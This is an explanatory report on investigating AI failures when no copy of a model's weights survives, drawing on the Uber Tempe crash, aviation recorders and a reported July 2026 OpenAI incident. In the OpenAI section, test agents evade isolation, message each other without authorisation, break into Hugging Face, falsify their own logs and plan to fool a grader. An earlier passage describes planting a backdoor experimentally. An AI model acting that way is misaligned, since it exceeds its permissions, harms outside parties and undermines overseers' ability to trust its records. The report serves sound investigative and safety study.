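# Investigating failures of AI systems that leave no copy of their weights

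## What a weight snapshot gives an investigator, and which learners have none

Investigating an AI failure means establishing, after an accident or some other harm, what an AI system did, why it did it and who is responsible. The work draws on accident investigation and on digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers. Its methods mostly rely on the assumption that a copy of the failed system still exists. That is reasonable for nearly every AI product in use, because the part that learned is a file, and files are easy to copy. A few kinds of machine, most of them still in laboratories, have no such file. They hold what they have learned in their own material, as voltages, the conductance of microscopic components or the connections between living cells. Some keep changing for as long as they run, and one accident can destroy both the machine and everything it had learned.

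An artificial neural network, the design behind most current AI, consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by quantities called weights, adds the results and passes on a new number. A training procedure repeatedly compares the network's answers with better ones and adjusts the weights slightly, until the answers are good enough. One network can read traffic signs while another with identical wiring reads X-rays, only because their weights differ. The largest models have about a trillion weights. A weight snapshot, which engineers usually call a checkpoint, is a complete copy of the weights at one moment, from which the same system can be run again.

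A little notation helps with what follows. If x is the input, w the weights and y the output, the system computes

y = f(x, w).

In many products w stays frozen once the product is in service. A system that goes on learning has another rule, which turns the weights at step t into the weights at the next step:

w(t+1) = g(w(t), x(t), s(t)),

where s(t) stands for everything else that affects the update, such as feedback or random numbers. With a frozen system, an investigator needs one copy of w, and its date hardly matters. With a learning system, the investigator needs either w at the moment of failure, or an earlier w together with an unbroken record of x and s and exact knowledge of g. On a digital computer f and g are programs, so whoever holds the programs has that knowledge already.

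### Four uses of a saved copy

The most obvious use of a snapshot is to replay the failure by loading the weights, feeding in the recorded inputs and checking whether the model makes the same mistake. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car keeps training on the road, misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The manufacturer's original file no longer matches the car's weights because training has changed them. The paper's tool takes images of the computer's main memory and its graphics processor's memory, finds the weights in them and rebuilds the model on another machine. It recovered all 30 models tested, the largest with about 94 million weights, and each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the one in service.

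The tool also worked on models during training. The researchers captured memory ten times at five-minute intervals and, partway through, added poisoned images to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a particular mark on the input trigger a wrong answer. In one network, the backdoor's success rate rose from near zero to 97.9 percent in a single interval, while ordinary accuracy stayed near 95 percent. A series of snapshots can therefore show when a fault appeared, even if the system's everyday performance didn't reveal it.

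A copy also lets the investigator change one factor at a time. An accident happens only once, with the light, road and traffic all acting together. The investigator can rerun the same scene with the weights w fixed, remove a sticker from the sign, and see whether the answer changes. Another test is to keep the input x fixed and swap in last month's weights. This second test needs more than one snapshot, which is why *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, lists training checkpoints and the original base model alongside the final model.

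A weight snapshot also lets an investigator inspect the model's internals. In the car simulation, Oygenblik's team compared a test that uses only the model's answers with one that uses the recovered weights. The answers-only test took roughly two days per run and found none of the planted backdoors; its highest suspicion score was 2.572, against a threshold of 4.0. The test on the weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model in about an hour and a half, with four false alarms that closer inspection could rule out. The team compared only one method of each kind, on backdoors the researchers had planted themselves, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other faults.

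How much inspecting a model helps in a real inquiry is debatable. Staeves and colleagues point out that nobody has evaluated the methods for explaining a network's answers as forensic tools, that most of these methods need valid input data which an investigator may not have, and that the uncertainty in their results has not been measured. They advise starting with documents, audit results and version histories, and treat the model itself as close to a last resort. If they are right, losing the model hinders an inquiry less than one might think. But their advice applies mainly to understanding the inside of a network. Replay and one-factor tests don't require that understanding, because the investigator only has to run the model and compare outputs.

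The last use of a snapshot is to let someone else repeat the tests. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a standard reference for computer incidents, tell investigators to make a bit-level copy of the storage media and analyze a copy of that copy, because analysis almost certainly alters the evidence. The Association of Chief Police Officers for England, Wales and Northern Ireland (ACPO, 2011) asks for a record of every process applied to digital evidence, so that an independent third party can repeat those processes and get the same result. Weights on a disk make it easy to do both, and the manufacturer's expert and the victim's expert can each have the same file. If a machine learns whenever it runs, the first expert's tests alter the evidence, so the second expert examines a slightly different machine.

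A snapshot alone is not enough for any of this. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a replay may also depend on how the input was prepared, the random seed, the settings in force, and the state of any databases and tools the model consulted. Even when the evidence is faithfully preserved, a replay may fail to reproduce the event.

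### Mortal computation

Copying a model's weights works well because exactly the same model can run on physically different digital computers. Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, says this makes the model immortal but requires a lot of energy and precise fabrication. He suggests that machines that learn could avoid these requirements by giving up this property. Very low-power analog hardware could compute with the electrical peculiarities of a particular chip, provided somebody finds a learning algorithm that exploits them without a good description of them. Hinton calls this mortal computation: "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge."

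A younger mortal machine can still learn from an older one by imitating its outputs. Hinton calls this slow and painful, and thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, partly because thousands of identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Mortal machines appeal because they use less energy. But imitation requires a working older machine, and after a crash an investigator has only the record of what it did. A machine trained on that record is a surrogate that should agree with the original in the situations the record covers but may disagree elsewhere.

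Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, interpret Hinton's term "mortal computation" to mean that each copy of the hardware needs its own unique parameters. In the notation above, f differs from chip to chip. If a laboratory made a full readout of a dead chip, measuring every element of its learned state, and wrote the values into another chip from the same production line, the second chip could still answer differently. A readout becomes a snapshot only when it comes with hardware on which those values have the same effect, or with an accurate enough description of that hardware. Hinton's argument does not rule out measuring a chip in enough detail to capture both its weights and its peculiarities, as long as the chip survives, and that would recover more than imitation could.

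*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) has since given the idea a theory, which starts from thermodynamics. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary computers use vastly more than that, much of it to move data between separate memory and processor, which takes nearly 100 times the power of the arithmetic. A machine that computes where it stores its weights avoids this transfer, but it may also leave no point at which anyone could copy them. The memory images in the self-driving example worked because an ordinary computer has to lay out its weights in memory before it can use them.

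Ororbia and Friston then define a mortal computer in five parts. It has a boundary with its surroundings and an internal structure that models them. It has needs tied to its own persistence. It regulates itself to keep those needs within limits, much as a body regulates its temperature. It infers, learns and reshapes its own structure by reducing "free energy", roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. Its designers develop the hardware and software together. Ororbia and Friston sort such machines into homeostatic ones, which correct departures from a target; allostatic ones, which also adapt ahead of need; and autopoietic ones, which repair and reproduce themselves. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ororbia restates the central idea that the software is inseparable from the hardware.

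This definition is much stricter than Hinton's. It excludes a chip that stores its weights in analog components but has no needs and does nothing to keep itself going. An investigator can ignore most of the extra conditions, because the evidence is lost whenever the knowledge can't be separated from the hardware, whether or not the machine maintains itself. The wider class can be called "physical learners", meaning machines whose own material changes as they learn and that have no separate file of weights. A physical learner's learned state is whatever physical condition serves as its weights.

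The existing machines that Ororbia and Friston list vary in how easily an investigator could record their state. The homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the cybernetician Ross Ashby, went through combinations of switch settings until its variables came back into range. An investigator could have written those settings down by hand. Another device grew iron threads between platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic solution, and the threads carried current and joined into stable networks. A thread dissolved when its current stopped, so switching the machine off to preserve the evidence would have destroyed it, although networks that had been stable for longer broke down more slowly.

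### Three ways of having no snapshot

Even when the machine survives and an investigator can examine it, its state w may have changed since the failure. Digital systems that learn in service have this problem too if nobody saves copies. In the backdoor experiment a late copy was still useful because the backdoor remained after ten minutes of further training on clean data, but other faults may not persist. The state of a physical learner can also drift, meaning that it changes without a training signal. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026), a paper about why brains sleep, contrasts silicon and copper, whose properties stay essentially static through years of use, with living neural tissue, which rebuilds itself as it computes. An investigator therefore can't assume that a culture of neurons left alone over a weekend is still in the state it was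 in when it failed.

The accident may have destroyed the state through fire, impact or loss of power. An investigator can then use an earlier readout if one exists, recordings of inputs and outputs, and sister units, which are machines of the same design with their own learning histories. For a digital learner, the investigator could compute the lost weights step by step from an early copy and a complete record. For a physical learner, nobody knows g exactly, because g is the behaviour of one particular piece of material, and small errors can build up over the steps.

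In other cases, nobody could ever have read the state, even if the machine is intact. Its components may be too small or too numerous to measure, or measuring them may disturb the state. Whether engineers can read out analog weights depends on the chip. If an unreadable machine survives, investigators can still do what they can't with a destroyed one, which is try inputs on it and watch what it does, though it may learn from each trial.

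These conditions can combine, and a physical learner in a bad accident might meet all of them.

An investigator may still be able to get a system's weights when its hardware can't be read. Wright's group propose "physical foundation models", devices that would build a trained network permanently into the structure of a material. No such device exists yet. In their worked example, tiny variations in how a block of glass bends light encode the parameters. Each parameter takes up about a cubic micrometre, so a trillion would fit in a tube a metre long and about a millimetre across. The researchers expect that repair and reverse engineering at microscopic scale would be practically impossible. But the makers would have trained the network, or designed the structure, on a computer before fabricating anything, and the design file would survive any crash.

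How accurately the file records the weights depends on the hardware. The company Taalas has already hard-wired Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, into a digital chip called HC1. For that chip, the file should give the weights exactly, so no unique information is lost if a chip is destroyed. An analog device would match its design only approximately. Wright and colleagues expect copies to vary, to differ from their simulation, and to degrade with age. To compensate, they suggest adding small programmable networks before or after the fixed part, trained separately for each copy if the copies differ enough. An investigator would want to secure those networks first, because they might be the only part of the machine that differed from the file by more than manufacturing error. They would also be easy to copy because they are digital.

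The same proposal mentions a variant whose parameters change according to the hardware's internal dynamics and are neither fixed at fabrication nor programmable from outside. This variant would be a physical learner, with no design file for its final state.

### Where the weights rank as evidence

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the investigation of AI failures its name and first defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They separated the forensics of training, of the application around the model, of the model itself, and of the "substrate", the hardware and software that host it. They considered substrate forensics essentially ordinary digital forensics, with a few oddities such as cosmic rays flipping bits in memory. Separating the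 substrate from the model no longer helps with a physical learner, because the two are one object. They allowed for examining a replica when the original cannot be inspected, and noted that the field still needed ways to quantify the uncertainty of results.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the record of how the model was developed. One with grey-box access has logs, instructions and other traces of the system in use, but not the model's internals. One with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and timing. Their hypothetical example is a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed it can reconstruct part of the path with medium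 confidence. An outside regulator, working from a surrogate after the model has changed, can reach only a low-confidence conclusion.

They also propose an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears so that investigators know what to collect first. The idea comes from Brezinski and Killalea, whose list for ordinary computers starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and later the disk. The version for AI systems has nine steps.

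| Rank | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working values in the AI processor's memory | Instruments installed before the incident |
| 2 | The full input assembled for the model | Logging or interception at the time |
| 3 | Network traffic and commands to other software, in transit | A capture already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer | Ordinary memory forensics, with little support for AI software |
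| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Whether anyone had switched logging on |
| 6 | Document stores that the model consults | A dated copy, since the store keeps changing |
| 7 | Records of an AI agent's actions, and its accumulated memory | Whether the surrounding software kept them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Holding them, or the help of whoever does |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model | Usually the original developer's help |

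Weights come eighth because they are a file on a disk, relatively stable and easy to recover for anyone who holds them. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the evidence that best explains a failure tends to be durable but held by the provider, while the harmed party can reach only shorter-lived traces, if someone recorded them. Getting the weights therefore requires the provider's cooperation, which a contract or court order might secure.

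A physical learner's weights belong near the top of the table. They closely fit the description of rank 1, because new activity may overwrite them from one moment to the next and recovery usually requires instruments installed before the incident. Their exact place depends on the material. Charge on a capacitor leaks away soon after the power fails, while neurons in a dish last as long as someone keeps them warm and fed. Some memory components hold their conductance without power, which would put them lower in the table if they survive the accident.

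Ordinarily, somebody has white-box access to the system, even if the investigator does not. With a physical learner, the manufacturer may own the drawings, the training data and the wreck, and still have at most grey-box access to the machine that failed. A court cannot order the company to hand over the weights, because nobody has them.

Staeves and colleagues found no need for a category of evidence that requires new acquisition techniques, reasoning that AI systems "fundamentally are computer programs" and leave traces in the same places as other programs. They add that such a category could easily be added if someone found an example, and the learned state of a physical learner seems to be one.

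No published investigation of a failed physical learner appears to exist. Papers on failure in brain-inspired hardware instead try to predict what a network can withstand. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019), a typical example, warns that a failure in a mission-critical application could be disastrous and studies how networks tolerate the loss of single neurons or synapses. The forensic frameworks have had little testing even on digital systems. Staeves's group checked theirs against one real inquiry, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet evaluated theirs on a body of real cases. The nearest evidence comes from accidents, mostly in aviation, where investigators had to manage without a recording or a working copy of the machine, and from laboratory systems that learn in their own material and that researchers could measure while intact.

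## Two investigations in which the model survived

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's other Volvo test cars ran the same software, so the crash couldn't have destroyed the only copy. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI kept the weights of the model behind most of the activity. In both cases the investigators still had the model but made surprisingly little use of it. Most of what they established came from logs, documents and people.

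### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of serious transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. Its report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency also published a file of 44 supporting items, docket HWY18MH010.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It then predicted the object's path from this assumed goal and the object's tracking history, the positions where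 the sensors had already detected it.

The software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. It also assigned no goal to any object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. The log shows how these two rules affected the software's predictions of the path of a woman walking steadily across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Planned or actual response |
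|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
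| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

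The radar first detected her about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, and it didn't place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

By then Uber's emergency rules applied. The company had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how abruptly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software waited one second before doing anything, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. It didn't alert the operator when this pause began. If capped braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the pause, the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact.

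Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds left, and under Uber's limits it needed roughly 40 metres to stop. The Tempe police estimated that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, ignoring any delay before the brakes responded. So the car might just have stopped in time if the software had used all the braking available. An investigator can work this out from the log and the written limits, without a copy of the model.

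The log also shows why the car was already losing speed 1.5 seconds before impact. It was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. From a record of the car's motion alone, investigators could not have told whether it was slowing for the turn or reacting to the pedestrian. Even with the full log, a communication delay made it unclear whether the gentle slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

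### Logs, rules and people

Almost everything in the table came from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the docket item on the driving software, the company supplied a summary of the data and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor and motion recordings. The group responsible for the report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo.

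Investigators could check some of Uber's data against the Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The motion data from the two sources agreed. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian or what path it had predicted for her, so investigators depended on Uber for that information.

The log records the sequence of events, and the design rules explain most of it. Without knowing the rule on tracking history, an investigator would see the software repeatedly treat a moving object as stationary for no obvious reason. The one-second pause would also look like a malfunction to someone who didn't know the rule on emergencies.

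Interviews were less reliable. The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It attributed several contributing failures, including poor oversight of operators, to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's records showed that it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

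Nobody appears to have examined the weights. The investigators' account covers the software's sensors, rules, logs and later modifications, but largely leaves open why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. The NTSB attributes this to her position away from a crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But according to the report, the software could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian; it just didn't assign that person an explicit goal. The missing allowance therefore explains the wrong predictions better than the wrong classifications. With the version of the software involved in the crash, someone could have rerun the recorded scene without the bicycle to see whether the classification changed.

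Uber did simulate the crash, but with software from September 2018, six months newer than the version in the car. The company reported that the newer version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, to predict that a pedestrian might cross mid-block, and to brake in an emergency without first waiting a second. The simulation suggests that the new version would have handled this scene, but it can't show which change was responsible or why the old classifier failed.

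Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. It tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally, and both companies had an interest in the outcome. Still, the test supported the finding that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, which had nothing to do with the failed model.

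### What the docket contains

Staeves and colleagues used the Tempe docket to test their evidence catalogue, FALC, which divides an AI system's life cycle into seven stages according to the kind of evidence each one produces. They started from 20 existing descriptions of how companies build AI, then dropped the usual ordering of the stages because they feared that an investigator who suspected a fault at one stage might not search the later ones.

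They found 30 pieces of AI-related evidence, which they call artifacts, and sorted them by stage.

| Stage | Artifacts in the Tempe docket |
|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | 26 |
| Data acquisition | 0 |
| Data preparation | 0 |
| Model development | 0 |
| Model integration | 1 |
| Deployment | 0 |
| Use | 4 |

The column adds up to 31 because the list of sensors appears under two stages. All 30 artifacts come from six of the 44 docket items. Twenty of the 26 governance entries are policies and procedures, many about staff, such as rules on seat belts, drug tests and hiring.

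These counts are a poor guide to importance, because the entire second-by-second log counts as one artifact and so does the seat belt policy. The stages with no artifacts are more informative. The researchers found no training data in the docket and nothing from the model development stage, which would include the trained model, its checkpoints and its training settings. They chose the case partly because it "exercises different stages across the life cycle", but the artifacts they found fall into only three of the seven stages. A single case can't show whether that pattern is typical of AI investigations.

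Investigators managed without Uber's model because engineers had surrounded it with rules that people could read, so the zeros don't show that losing a model hardly matters. The log was also useful because programmers had divided the task into classification, prediction and planning, and the software recorded the result of each step. A physical learner that went straight from sensor signals to steering and braking might have no such steps to log. Any equivalent of the rule on tracking history would exist only in the learner's material.

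### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The OpenAI case is closer to that situation, because nobody had written the rules that produced the agents' behaviour. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands on a computer. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

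About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They attributed about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

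Investigators had far more to read than in Tempe. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also gave METR a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. Like the Volvo modules, these logs could be used to check what happened without relying on records controlled by the company under investigation.

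Technical resets had wiped parts of many transcripts. To measure the gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The agents had also used an earlier message board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it rebuilt the server involved. OpenAI reports in its technical account that it had taken the old server offline the day before and preserved its storage.

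At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, were also false, because an agent had interfered with the system that ran its commands. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Logs in Tempe could be incomplete or come from an interested party, but the driving software could not rewrite them. When a learning machine can reach its own recorder, investigators also have to consider that it may have altered the record.

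There was also too much material for three people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes, including reporting differences between datasets that didn't exist. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

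### A snapshot that nobody could run

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into two companies' systems, but it meant the investigators worked much as they would have if the model had been destroyed, even though a complete snapshot existed.

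OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its findings, doesn't mention any examination of the model's internals, but it describes one test that required a working model. OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with public ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, which was probably not the research model, since that had been locked away. If so, the result shows that test conditions can change the rate greatly, but not how much they changed it for the model that led the attack.

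OpenAI also ran its monitoring software over the saved transcripts and concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Replaying the monitor this way requires only the transcripts.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers by cheating. But in their chains of thought they assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack gained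 them nothing. Investigators learned this by comparing what the agents had written with how the grader worked.

The transcripts also showed that agents recognised what they were doing. One noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

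The agents' written reasoning did not settle their motive, however. METR had its analysis agents sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the grader, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. The grader was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 percent. METR concluded that the attack was mainly about understanding the grader. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver, though it also describes agents continuing because of what they believed about the grader. METR says that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the sorting closely.

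It could help to rerun the model, telling it beforehand exactly how the grader works and changing nothing else, and count how many agents still attack. Reading more transcripts can't replace that test, because the model's chain of thought may leave out or misstate what drove the behaviour.

The origin of the behaviour is even less certain. OpenAI reviewed records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as the run went on, and the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, which OpenAI believes grew out of training models to work in teams. The company says only that the first trend "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Both trends are consistent with that explanation but don't test it. If OpenAI saved checkpoints, it could run each one through the same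 exercises to see when the tendency appeared, much as the memory captures in the self-driving experiment showed when a backdoor took hold, but its summary reports no such test.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded three questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, though this has little to do with the weights. It suspects that some outside process shut them down.

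As in Tempe, ordinary company records were enough to reveal failures of oversight. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's statement establishes that its models acted outside the test, but not which records the company kept, whether it reran the model, or whether it examined the model's internals.

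### Findings that needed a working model

If every copy of each model had vanished on the day of the failure, but the logs, documents and witnesses had remained, few of the published findings would have been at risk.

- In Tempe, Uber could not have reported that its revised software would have braked in time, unless it had first built a new system from scratch. The September 2018 version was a later release of the software that crashed. The timeline, the design faults, the operator's distraction and Volvo's simulation would all have survived.
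- In the OpenAI case, the hundredfold effect of the test conditions would be missing if the company measured it on the research model. If it used another model, as seems likely, no published finding would be missing.
- For Anthropic, the public statement that its models had hacked real systems doesn't identify any finding that depended on keeping them.

If the models had not survived, the larger loss would have been the tests that nobody had yet run. Uber could have rerun the software version involved in the crash to find out why it misclassified the pedestrian, and OpenAI can still decrypt its model and repeat the exercises with an honest description of the grader.

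## What flight recorders capture, and what they leave out about the pilot

Air accident investigators can't rerun a pilot, because nobody can copy what a pilot keeps learning throughout a career, and a fatal crash destroys it. In that respect, a pilot is more like a physical learner than Uber's driving software or OpenAI's agents were. Large aircraft carry two protected recorders that investigators can work from. The flight data recorder stores measurements, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound.

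### From scratched foil to memory chips

US regulators drafted their first recorder rule in the early 1940s after a series of airline crashes. They withdrew it in 1944 and a second version in 1948, because nobody could supply a suitable device (Grossi, 2006, *Aviation Recorder Overview*). The rule that lasted took effect in July 1958 and required large airliners flying above 25,000 feet to record altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. Early recorders scratched these readings as lines on metal foil. The foil moved six inches an hour, so a minute of flight took up a tenth of an inch, and investigators read the scratches through a microscope.

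David Warren, a scientist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, wanted to record the crew's voices too. According to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*, his prototype held four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings, and new speech erased the oldest. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder* reports that British officials were enthusiastic but Australian ones were not. In June 1960 a Fokker F27 crashed while landing at Mackay, Queensland, killing 29 people. The inquiry reached no definite conclusion about the cause and recommended recorders for all airliners, according to *Black box flight recorders* by the ATSB, Australia's accident investigation agency. Australia became the first country to require voice recorders, from January 1963 according to Campbell, an ATSB investigator. The United States followed in 1966.

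Later accidents added to what recorders had to store. Two Boeing 737s crashed in the 1990s, at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh, and neither plane's recorder logged the rudder. The NTSB then asked for data on both the crew's control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces, and a 1997 rule required both. If a recorder logs only the rudder's movement, an investigator can't tell whether the pilot or the machinery caused it. The same problem arises with a learning machine that steers something, because its motors may not do what it commands.

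### What the recorders store now

Newly built airliners in the US must record at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. Some recorders log more than 1,000. Flight data recorders keep the last 25 hours of data.

The data recorder samples each parameter at intervals, so anything that starts and finishes between two samples may leave no trace. Tape units stored 64 numbers a second, each of 12 bits. By 2006, units with memory chips could store 256 a second, which still comes to only about 35 megabytes for 25 hours of flight. Engineers divide these numbers among the parameters. US rules require vertical acceleration to be recorded eight times a second, but altitude only once. The NTSB has pressed for higher rates for some parameters.

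The voice recorder has four channels. One usually records from a microphone above and between the pilots, which picks up clicks, alarms and engine noise as well as speech. Investigators can calculate engine speed from the pitch of the engine noise. For example, a fan with 18 blades turning 50 times a second makes a 900-hertz tone.

Regulators now require cockpit voice recorders to keep more sound. The first US requirement was 30 minutes and the next was two hours, which proved too short in at least 28 cases the NTSB has counted since 2003. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, and the European Union set a 25-hour minimum for airliners over 27,000 kilograms built from January 2021. The US Congress ordered the change in 2024. *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the FAA, the US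 aviation regulator, added it to the regulations in February 2026 and extended it to smaller aircraft. The FAA estimated the extra cost of a 25-hour unit at no more than $5,209.

The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* sets different deadlines for different aircraft. Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already have 25-hour recorders. Older ones have until 16 May 2030, so many can still legally fly with two-hour recorders. Other aircraft that must carry a voice recorder are covered if they are heavier models built from February 2027 or lighter ones built from February 2029.

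Manufacturers enclose only the recorder's memory in an armoured module, and they usually mount the recorder in the tail. The tests for that module have become much harder since 1958.

| Test | First US standard for data recorders | Current standard |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 100 g | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Intense fire, 1,100°C | 30 minutes, flames over half the recorder | 60 minutes, flames over all of it |
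| Slow fire, 260°C | None | 10 hours |
| Crushing | None | About 2,270 kg for five minutes on each axis |
| Piercing | None | About 227 kg dropped 3 metres onto a 6 mm point |
| Sea water | 36 hours | 30 days |
| Fuel, oil and other aircraft fluids | None | 24 hours |
| Deep-sea pressure | None | Equivalent to about 6,100 metres |

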